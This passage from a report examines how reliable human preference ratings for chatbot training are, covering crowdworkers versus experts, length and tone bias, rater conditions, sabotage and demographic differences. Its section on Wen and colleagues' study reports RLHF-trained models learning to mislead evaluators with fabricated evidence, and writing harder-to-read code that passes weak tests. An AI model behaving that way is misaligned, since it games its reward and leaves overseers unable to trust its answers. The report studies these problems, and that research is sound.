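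Some reversals would happen even if crowdworkers and experts were equally good. If every rater were independently right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, two unanimous pairs would choose opposite winners about 11% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68²). This estimate is rough, because MultiPref's raters could call a tie and some comparisons are harder than others. Still, a reversal rate of 9.2% doesn't by itself show that experts judge differently from crowdworkers. Comparing one pair of experts with another would help, but MultiPref has only two experts per item.

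Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, has judgements from the benchmark's own authors and from experts they recruited. On 246 sets of judgements where neither group was split, the two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. These two knowledgeable groups chose opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions and models differ.

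The models' overall win rates are better evidence of a systematic difference between the two groups. When Jha replaced the experts' labels with the crowdworkers', the six models' win rates changed by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so random mistakes alone would probably produce smaller shifts. The two groups therefore seem to have somewhat different preferences, but many of the individual reversals may be noise.

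Even so, both groups ranked the six models in the same order. A win rate is an average, so if experts reverse ten of the crowd's verdicts on a model, five in its favour and five against, its win rate stays the same. The ranking changes only if the net shift is larger than the gap between two neighbouring models. Most gaps were at least 2.5 points, but two models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. In 28% of Jha's resamples of the data, at least one model changed rank.

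Rankings with more models are more likely to change when the raters change, because the models are closer together. Jha calculates that if the win rates covered the same range and shifted by the same typical amount, a change of raters would have an 86% chance of moving at least one model in a ranking of ten, and a 99.97% chance in a ranking of twenty. The calculation assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that their win rates shift independently, and Jha has only six models to test it on. Moving one model by one place may not matter much, but the result is a good reason not to treat a stable ranking as proof that the individual labels are reliable.

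Jha also used three AI judges, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen and one of Google's Gemma, to rate a sample of 2,500 comparisons. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The largest gap was for a Qwen model, which agreed with crowdworkers 53.8% of the time and with experts 46.9%. A developer that reports how often its AI judge "agrees with humans" could therefore get a better figure by hiring crowdworkers rather than experts for the test.

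The lean towards the crowd is fairly small and depends on some choices in the analysis. The figures above include only comparisons where the judge's verdict stayed the same when Jha swapped the order of the answers. Across all comparisons, the lean shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the three judges it is no longer clearly different from zero. An earlier run with half the sample also failed to confirm the effect for one Qwen model. Other flaws in the judges were larger. Swapping the order of the answers reversed their choices on 24% to 45% of comparisons, and one judge gave the same verdict only 47% of the time after a change in the output format.

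Nobody knows why the judges lean this way. Jha hypothesizes that developers may have trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but has no information about their training data.

### Fiction and emotional support

Whether lay and expert readers agree can depend on what they are comparing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. The lay readers, recruited through the online platform Prolific, were all native English speakers with a college degree. Everyone chose the better-written passage in some pairs and the one closer to the author's style in others,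 where they could refer to the original passage.

In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were prompted with the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers, which gave 150 pairs of human and AI passages. In the other, the researchers first trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which gave 90 pairs. Three trained readers and about 20 lay readers judged each pair, and the table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The percentages for the prompted models are converted from the published odds ratios.

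| AI passage | Question | Trained readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a prompted model | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| From a prompted model | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| From a model trained on the author | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| From a model trained on the author | Better written | 58% | 70% |

When the AI was only prompted, trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers thought the AI wrote slightly better. Once the AI had learned from an author's books, both groups preferred its writing, lay readers by a wider margin. The researchers think the extra training removed habits that only the trained readers had objected to. Software that detects AI writing recognized 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those written after the extra training. Among the prompted passages, trained readers tended to reject the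 more detectable ones, and lay readers were much less bothered by them. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

Trained readers also agreed with each other more than lay readers did. On writing quality, kappa among trained readers was 0.41 for the prompted models and 0.67 for the specially trained ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among lay readers. Lay readers as a group slightly preferred AI, but one reader's choice was a poor predictor of another's. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this because they see lay readers' tastes as diverse. Careless reading would also lower agreement, though the readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences.

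The trained readers were not obviously right. They had written the human passages and came from similar programmes, so they may have favoured the prose those programmes teach. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that lay readers are closer to the book-buying public, and someone who enjoys a clichéd passage hasn't made a mistake. Judging style is different, because readers could compare both passages with the original. When trained readers consistently saw a difference in style and lay readers split evenly, the lay readers probably missed it.

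Crowdworkers and experts also differ in how they judge emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), agreement between crowdworkers and trained experts on the qualities of supportive messages ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. These figures are weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences in score more than small ones. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of 21 qualities. Some of this disagreement might disappear if people compared two messages instead of scoring them, because a rater who adds a point to every message still prefers the same one.

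Experts can agree quite well on this kind of task. The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, though the second estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.85). The two studies used different messages and scales, but together they suggest that training gives people a shared standard for empathy that most crowdworkers don't have. They don't show that a distressed user would benefit more from the replies the experts prefer.

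### Disagreement among experts

On some tasks, experts agree with each other only slightly more often than chance. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had an AI system carry out small research projects and write reports on them. They recruited 50 people online who had a graduate degree and either verified expertise in computer science or a specialization in AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people assigned to each pair. Two experts who read the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

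An AI judge agreed with individual experts more often, 68% of the time, and sided with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. It could do this without being a better judge than the experts, because siding with the majority raises agreement. If five people split four to one, two of them picked at random agree 60% of the time, but a judge that sides with the majority agrees with 80% of them. The difference could also be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

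Experts may not agree with their own earlier judgments. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, 2026) studied nine experts, three researchers in language technology and six IT workers, who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. When they scored some of the proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't state how many scores they compared, and it could have been as few as eight, so this is weak evidence about how much experts' scores change in general.

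The same experts wrote down the criteria they used. Lin and colleagues then modified a language model to imitate each expert, with and without these criteria. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for one. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or the method may be bad at using written rules. If the first explanation is right, a developer can't count on an expert's checklist to make lay raters judge like experts.

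Lay raters sometimes agree with each other more than the experts in Artiles and colleagues' test did. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), volunteers who didn't need to know the subject compared the helpfulness of 60 pairs of answers to engineering questions and 60 pairs to cooking questions. They agreed on 69.3% of the engineering pairs and 77.2% of the cooking pairs. Perhaps these answers were easier to compare than research reports. No expert judged the answers, so the volunteers may also have agreed because they shared a bad habit.

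### Which tasks need experts

Experts seem least necessary when a task requires only careful reading of a short text. Snow and colleagues found that several crowdworkers together can often match an expert on such tasks at low cost. This works only if the labelling scheme is clear enough for untrained people to apply.

For checkable facts, the experts' main advantage may be that they look things up. The Berkeley students in Chiang and colleagues' test had a search engine and a few minutes per answer. Lay raters with the same time and instructions might have caught many of the same errors. The test can't confirm this, because it changed both who judged the answers and how carefully they checked. This explanation is probably less true in fields where raters need training to know what to look up.

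The case for using experts is strongest when raters must judge skill, such as fidelity to an author's style or the use of recognized techniques of emotional support. Trained people agree with each other on these much more than lay raters do, so they are probably detecting something real. But if neither answer has the faults that experts are trained to notice, lay raters may well choose the same answer as experts.

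Jha's results suggest that hiring experts to rate answers to general chatbot questions would change many individual labels but wouldn't produce a single expert standard, because the experts disagree so much among themselves. Averages over many comparisons are more reliable, and lay raters can usually identify the better of two models when the gap between them is large. The originality or promise of research and business ideas may be harder still to judge, and even well-qualified experts disagree about it.

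When the choice is a matter of taste, a developer who wants fiction the general public enjoys should give more weight to the 516 lay readers than to the 28 writers.

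## What happens when raters cannot or do not check the answer?

A rater who can't tell which answer is right still has to choose one. Suppose two answers disagree about whether two common medicines are safe to take together. A pharmacist would know which is right. Most other people would have to look it up, and if they don't have time, they will probably judge the answers by their presentation. They may pick the one that is longer, uses numbered steps, has no spelling mistakes and is confidently worded.

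Detail and confidence are often reasonable signs that a person knows a subject. Someone who writes two detailed, confident paragraphs about drug interactions probably knows more about them than someone who writes one vague sentence. But a language model can produce detail, tidy formatting and confidence whether or not the facts are right, and training on preference labels pushes it to produce more of whatever raters reward.

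### Length and tone

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how much raters notice by comparing answers with known faults. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that need no special knowledge. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors and some had language mistakes, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. They checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended faults.

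On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 American crowdworkers with good track records compared every pair of answer types in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were well-educated readers rather than specialists.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If one kind of answer is rated d points above another, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a tie as half a win. Apart from the scale, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use.

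| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowdworkers rated a long answer with several major errors 55 points above a short correct one, which gives the long answer an expected score of 58%. The experts' ratings give it 31%. When both answers were long, crowdworkers favoured the correct one over the one with several major errors, but its expected score was only 59%, compared with 83% under the experts' ratings. Halving an answer's length lowered its crowdworker rating by 72 to 121 points, whereas several major errors lowered it by 66 points for a long answer and 33 for a short one.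 The experts also preferred longer answers, but they penalised errors much more than the crowdworkers did. The experts' ratings are imprecise, because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, because 100 words can hold more useful advice than 50. To check whether crowdworkers had noticed the errors but cared more about detail, Wu and Aji also had people rate accuracy separately. Crowdworkers rated short correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955, so they seem to have missed the errors or not looked for them.

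Some of these errors took no expertise to spot. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but most people need nearly a minute to read two 100-word answers, so a worker in a hurry could have judged many pairs without reading both answers in full.

Confidence can mislead raters as well. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first looked at which faults affect an overall score. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, an overall score from 1 to 5. A second group marked which of ten faults each text had. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

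Hosking and colleagues checked whether crowdworkers were paying attention by mixing in some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so the great majority were attentive. But they also marked these answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than normal ones, though an answer to the wrong question needn't be either. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression and then judge individual faults to fit it. If so, a good impression could make raters miss real errors.

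In a second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to answer either with caution and uncertainty or with authority. Crowdworkers again marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction about tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
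|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors in about one in fifty authoritative answers, their lowest rate for any tone, while the researchers found errors in about one in four, their highest. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The researchers say that cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Each of their percentages is based on roughly 50 to 60 answers, so the true error rates may differ less between tones than the table shows. They also acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

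The crowdworkers could have found more errors, since their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took under three minutes. In that time they had to read both answers and check each for seven kinds of fault.

Answers that people found more assertive also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). This may be partly justified, because good answers may deserve to sound confident. Answers written under the cautious instruction scored worst, but that instruction also raised the share of requests that models refused from 3.5% to 24%, and people dislike refusals.

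Hosking and colleagues also examined whether training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model when the two had similar quality scores. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, since the models differed in other ways. Two of the three worked at Cohere.

### Training a model on unreliable approval

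Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on imperfect ratings in a reading task and a programming task to see whether the models got better at the tasks or only at winning approval.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The evaluator could consult the passage, but most adults would need around a quarter of an hour to read its 5,000 or so tokens (roughly 3,700 words). In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

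The 35 evaluators for the reading task came from Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The programming evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts ($3 rather than $1.50 in the reading task). For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions. The answers came from models before and after RLHF, and the evaluators did not know which model had written each one.

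Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two different reward models, one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena and one that had learned from people who rated answers and arguments for this kind of task without a time limit. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so during training a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest of the benchmark's tests for that problem. To count as correct, it had to pass all of them, 34 on average.

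| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Evaluators' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, ratings of the same kind of task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were hardly ever more correct than before. In programming, the evaluators' error rate rose by almost exactly as much as their approval rate. If correctness barely changed, nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to programs that didn't work. In one of the reading conditions, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

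The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers after RLHF. Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On reading questions, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before RLHF with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes, and 70.2% after it. In programming, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. After RLHF, evaluators were more often highly confident when they accepted a wrong answer.

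Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. After training, the reading model picked evidence selectively or made it up, and gave consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes evaluators look for, so a faulty program could pass every test an evaluator thought of.

The programming result is perhaps less surprising than the reading result, because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two easy tests and it learned to pass tests of that kind. They defend this shortcut on the grounds that the test results correlated with human evaluators' judgments (0.59) nearly as well as the evaluators' judgments correlated with each other (0.63). The reading result with Chatbot Arena votes is closer to ordinary practice, because the reward came from real preference labels that developers commonly use.

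The three-minute limit matters a great deal, because people can do the reading task when they have time to read the passage. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced its answer key. The experiment doesn't show that models trained with RLHF would mislead raters as often without the limit. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each. A current chatbot would make fewer errors on these tasks, though the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

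### What lay raters miss in emotional support

Raters can also overlook parts of an answer when nothing in it is factually false. For *What Users Cannot See*, researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post as a close friend, as a therapist and with no assigned role. The researchers measured soothing, reframing and endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's view of what caused a problem or who was in the wrong. If a user writes that her sister missed the wedding out of spite, "that sounds painful" is soothing, while "yes, she did it to hurt you" is endorsement. Compared with having no role, both roles made replies more soothing, but the friend endorsed more and the therapist endorsed less.

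Then 94 American adults recruited on Prolific judged 90 of these replies, with about three people judging each one. The researchers compared their majority verdicts with those of two experts from a university counselling programme, using only the cases where both experts agreed.

| Quality | Present according to experts, and lay raters noticed it | Absent according to experts, and lay raters agreed |
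|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsement | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters therefore tended to see comfort where the experts saw none. They also tended to miss endorsement that the experts saw, even though the questionnaire specifically asked about it. The 60% figure represents 18 of 30 cases, with a confidence interval of 42% to 75%.

On their own, the raters' overall opinions would also have given a developer no reason to suspect that the friend and the therapist were treating users' grievances differently. On a scale from 0 to 4, the raters gave the friend's replies an average of 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and the replies without a role 2.73.

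It is less clear that the experts knew better. Their agreement with each other on how far a reply endorsed the user was only 0.40 on weighted kappa, a very imprecise estimate (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The lay raters' average score matched the experts' average about as well, at 0.41. Averages are less noisy than individual scores, so this doesn't show that a single lay rater is as good as an expert, and pairs of lay raters hardly agreed about endorsement (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Still, the experts disagreed enough that a developer couldn't treat one counsellor's ratings as the truth.

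Endorsement isn't always a fault either. The sister may have acted out of spite, and if she did, a friend who refuses to say so isn't being helpful. The researchers didn't measure whether endorsement left anyone worse off, but they found that a supportive tone makes it hard for raters to tell which of these things a reply is doing. This matters for the later question of why chatbots learn to agree with people.

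### Raters without enough time

Working conditions may explain why some raters don't check facts that they could. OSnews quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report based partly on accounts from six Google contract workers, who had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. Some of their deadlines were as short as three minutes, and Bloomberg saw documents with convoluted instructions. Some workers who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

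Wen and colleagues limited their reading task to three minutes. The Berkeley students in Chiang and colleagues' test needed at least that long to use a search engine to check a comparison. A practised rater might verify one drug dose in three minutes, but probably not a page of advice that mentions several.

Better-paid raters don't necessarily get more time to check answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelance communications expert, whom it calls Victoria, who worked for a leading AI lab through a company that recruits skilled professionals. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. At the same time, the project's workforce tripled, and workers had to compete for tasks. Under rules like these, careful checking can cost raters money. If a task allows ten minutes and a claim takes twelve to verify,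 a rater who verifies it isn't paid for the task, while one who trusts the confident answer is.

Other workers have made similar complaints. Half a dozen people who had worked for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, told The Christian Science Monitor that the experience was disheartening. One of them, Dr. Harbin, compared training Google's Gemini to grading the errors in a high schooler's plagiarized paper. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems.

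These accounts may not be typical, because a union campaigns for better conditions and workers with a grievance are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Workers can describe how little time they had, but they can't say how many of their labels would have changed if they'd had more.

### Random choices and sabotage

Some raters don't try to pick the better answer. A contractor who had trained models for various AI companies admitted in an interview with Cox to sometimes ignoring the answers and choosing at random, or deliberately choosing the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

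This is one anonymous person's testimony, so it can't show how many others do the same. But simple arithmetic suggests the contractor was mostly right about the effect. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gives a reward gap of 1.39. If a tenth of the labels are random, the better answer wins 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) and the gap shrinks to 1.21. If that tenth instead comes from saboteurs who choose the answer they think is worse, and they are right 80% of the time, the better answer wins 74% of the time and the gap is 1.05.

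A saboteur therefore does about twice as much damage as someone who clicks at random, but the better answer still gets the higher reward. To reverse that result, saboteurs would have to supply more than half of all labels, and random labels could not reverse it as long as some careful ones remained. The risk is greater for a narrow subject that only a few people rate, since one contractor might supply a large share of the labels.

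Random labels mostly cost the developer money. If careful raters chose the better answer 80% of the time but half of all labels were random, that answer would win only 65% of the time. The developer would then need at least four times as many labels to be equally sure which answer the careful raters preferred. It could buy the extra labels, or it could identify the raters who answer at random by giving all raters a few comparisons with an obvious winner.

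A shared cue is worse because it can make the reward favor the wrong answer. If an authoritative tone leads 60% of raters to choose an answer that contains a false claim, the correct answer's reward is 0.41 lower than the wrong one's. As in the jury calculation, more labels from the same pool of raters wouldn't help. The raters might pass every check for carelessness, because they read both answers, agree with their colleagues and honestly prefer the one they choose.

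Careless raters probably seldom choose at random. Someone with 30 seconds left on a task may glance at both answers and pick the longer or neater one. If many raters do this, their errors no longer average out. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers showed signs of both random clicking and a preference for longer answers. Their ratings of the twelve kinds of answer were much closer together than the experts' ratings, as they would be if some clicks were random. But they also rated the long version above the short one in all six pairs, which random clicking doesn't explain.

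### Raters who use AI

A rater can also save effort by asking a chatbot to do the job. All three contractors who spoke to Cox about their work for OpenAI said they weren't allowed to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One claimed to see it used "all the time" and said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another, who wanted "a little boost" with joyless work, shared what appeared to be their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

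Mercor, which hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it bans AI use and immediately removes anyone it catches, which supports the claim that removals happen. But the contractors are anonymous, "tons" isn't a rate, and the number of people caught could be very different from the number who use AI.

It is hard to know which raters are using AI. An internal document told the contractors who review others' work not to use AI-detection software, which it called unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern rather than any one clue. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished suspiciously fast. They mustn't tell a rater what made them suspicious, in case that helps the rater hide AI use. These clues come mostly from written comments, so AI use could be even harder to detect when a rater only clicks on the better answer, which leaves little evidence except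 the time taken. Reviewers may also wrongly accuse people whose own writing is repetitive.

Soon after chatbots became popular, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) reported that crowdworkers widely used language models for tasks that required them to produce text. This early measurement doesn't carry over directly to preference labels, because a chatbot saves a lot of effort when the task is to write something but much less when it is to click on one of two answers. Jobs that require written reasons for each score, as Project Lily does, fall somewhere in between.

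Raters' use of AI doesn't necessarily make their labels less accurate. When Wu and Aji used GPT-4 as a judge, it rated long correct answers 621 points above long answers with major errors, whereas the crowdworkers' ratings differed by only 66. A rater who secretly gave such comparisons to GPT-4 might have labeled them better than one who skimmed them. But GPT-4 also rated a long answer with several minor errors 110 points above a short correct one. If many raters use the same few chatbots, their labels will agree because they share the chatbots' biases.

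The loss is clearer when the developer wants to know what people like, because a chatbot's judgment of whether a joke is funny or a reply is too cold isn't a human reaction, however well argued. The developer would also be paying human wages for an AI's judgments, without knowing which labels came from the AI or being able to correct for its biases.

### Tired or distressed raters

Even a conscientious rater may judge answers differently after a bad week. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful or distressing work could gradually change which answers people prefer, and that a reward model could learn the change. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but haven't shown that it is true, and they make no claim about how any particular chatbot was trained.

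The usual assumption is that each comparison has a stable probability of going one way or the other. In this argument, the probability instead depends on the rater's state, such as their mood and attention. The reward model then learns from the average over all the states raters were in while working.

Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a reply that comforts the user at once and one that asks a careful question first, but strained raters prefer the comforting reply 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, the comforting reply wins 58% of the time (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5). The reward model would learn to score it 0.32 higher (ln(0.58/0.42)), although rested raters have no overall preference.

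Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned about lasting changes in raters' states that mostly push ratings in the same direction. Averaging would not remove the effect of these changes, even if each rater's state were independent of the others', though it would tend to cancel out passing moods that push in opposite directions. If raters also share a cause of strain, such as a cut in the time allowed per task, their labels are less independent, and a large dataset contains less information than its size suggests.

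Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose two ways psychological strain could affect preference data. Raters might still feel the effects of violent or abusive material they labelled earlier in the day when they compare chatbot answers, or the answers themselves might be distressing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference comparisons. It is therefore plausible that raters experience strain, but there is little evidence on whether it changes their choices, or in which direction.

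They also suggest what to look for in a model's replies, including unusually early and strong emotional validation. They haven't yet shown that they can measure this pattern reliably or that it indicates strain among raters. A chatbot might comfort people straight away because rested raters like that, or because the company asked for it. Researchers would have trouble separating these explanations by examining finished chatbots.

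The rating records would be more informative, but public datasets seldom show how long a rater had been working, what they had read before or whether they had taken a break. Developers often have some of this information. They could also give raters the same comparisons at the start of a shift and again after several hours of distressing material, then check whether their choices changed more than those of a group that did neutral work in between.

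## Do raters from different countries and groups prefer different answers?

Equally careful and well-informed raters can prefer different answers, because people differ in what they value and how they like to be spoken to. If these differences follow nationality, age or ethnicity, a developer could change what its reward model learns by recruiting raters somewhere else. OpenAI changed where it recruited between its summarization project and InstructGPT. Most preference data can't be used to check whether this matters, because the people who collected it didn't publish who the raters were.

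### Three studies that recorded who the raters were

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked raters' scores to detailed profiles of the raters. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for research. The American and British samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies covered other countries. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

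*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a much larger project limited to the United States and Britain. Participants, recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, talked to two unnamed models at once and chose the better one. The three researchers work for Prolific, which stands to gain if developers decide they need demographically balanced raters. They published their data, so others can check the analysis.

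*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, reports a survey of nationally representative samples in five countries, recruited by the polling company YouGov. Participants chose between prepared answers to prepared questions. The researchers then hired 3,603 other raters in the same countries to build a public preference dataset called Community Alignment.

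| | PRISM | Community Alignment survey | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 15,000 | 23,404 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | US, UK |
| Questions | Participants' own | 60 fixed questions, 20 per person | Participants' own |
| Answers | Up to four, drawn from 21 models | Four fixed answers per question | Two of 28 models, in conversation |
| Differences reported | Some models moved up to seven ranks by region | Wide range of preferred values within every country | Average shift of 2.8 ranks by age, 1.5 by politics, 1.3 by ethnicity |

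Shifts in rank are hard to interpret because a few votes can move a model several places when models are nearly tied. In PRISM, Meta's Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But these are among the largest shifts across many regions and 21 models, so chance probably inflates them. The American and British samples included at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving at most 900 for the rest of the world. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the top ten models depended largely on chance.

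HUMAINE has more people and fewer groups, so its results should be steadier. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the older group in both countries. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so some of the average shift of 2.8 places must be noise. But noise should affect the figures for politics and ethnicity at least as much, because HUMAINE generally divides people into more groups on those traits. The finding that age matters most is therefore more believable than the exact size of its effect.

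Even a dataset this large can have too few votes from small groups to compare models reliably. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reuses a later release of the HUMAINE votes to compare 15 models. One ethnic group cast only 1,392 of those votes, or about 13 for each of the 105 pairs of models. With so few votes per pair, an evenly divided group could easily appear to favour one model by two to one.

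### Different questions or different tastes?

Groups that rank models differently may have the same taste but ask different questions. Suppose everyone, young or old, prefers model X's answers 70% of the time on travel and 40% of the time on programming. If four fifths of older people's questions are about travel and the rest are about programming, they will prefer X 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4). If four fifths of younger people's questions are about programming and the rest are about travel, they will prefer X only 46% of the time. The two groups favour different models, although they would agree about any pair of answers.

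PRISM shows that different groups ask different questions. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as gender, age and birthplace predicted the topic. About 11% of the links tested were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and participants born in the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region.

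The researchers tried to limit the problem by comparing models only on data from people who had held equal numbers of the three kinds of conversation. This helps, but people could still choose different topics within each kind, such as abortion or immigration for a controversial conversation. The researchers also found 40 cases in which different people had scored an identical answer to the same message. The highest and lowest scores in each case were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people, for example, gave the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores ranging from 21 to 100. In 44 other cases, one person received identical answers from two models, and that person's two scores differed by only 5.8 points on average.

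Different questions can't explain a 35-point gap between scores for the same exchange. The gap may not be entirely a matter of taste, though, because some people may give lower scores to everything. Individuals may also be less consistent than the 5.8-point figure suggests, since they usually saw both copies of the answer together and could give them matching scores. Having them rate the answer again a week later would be a harder test of consistency. The 40 exchanges, many of them greetings, are far too few to compare countries or age groups. Kirk and colleagues say that in some of their comparisons they cannot separate different preferences from different conversations.

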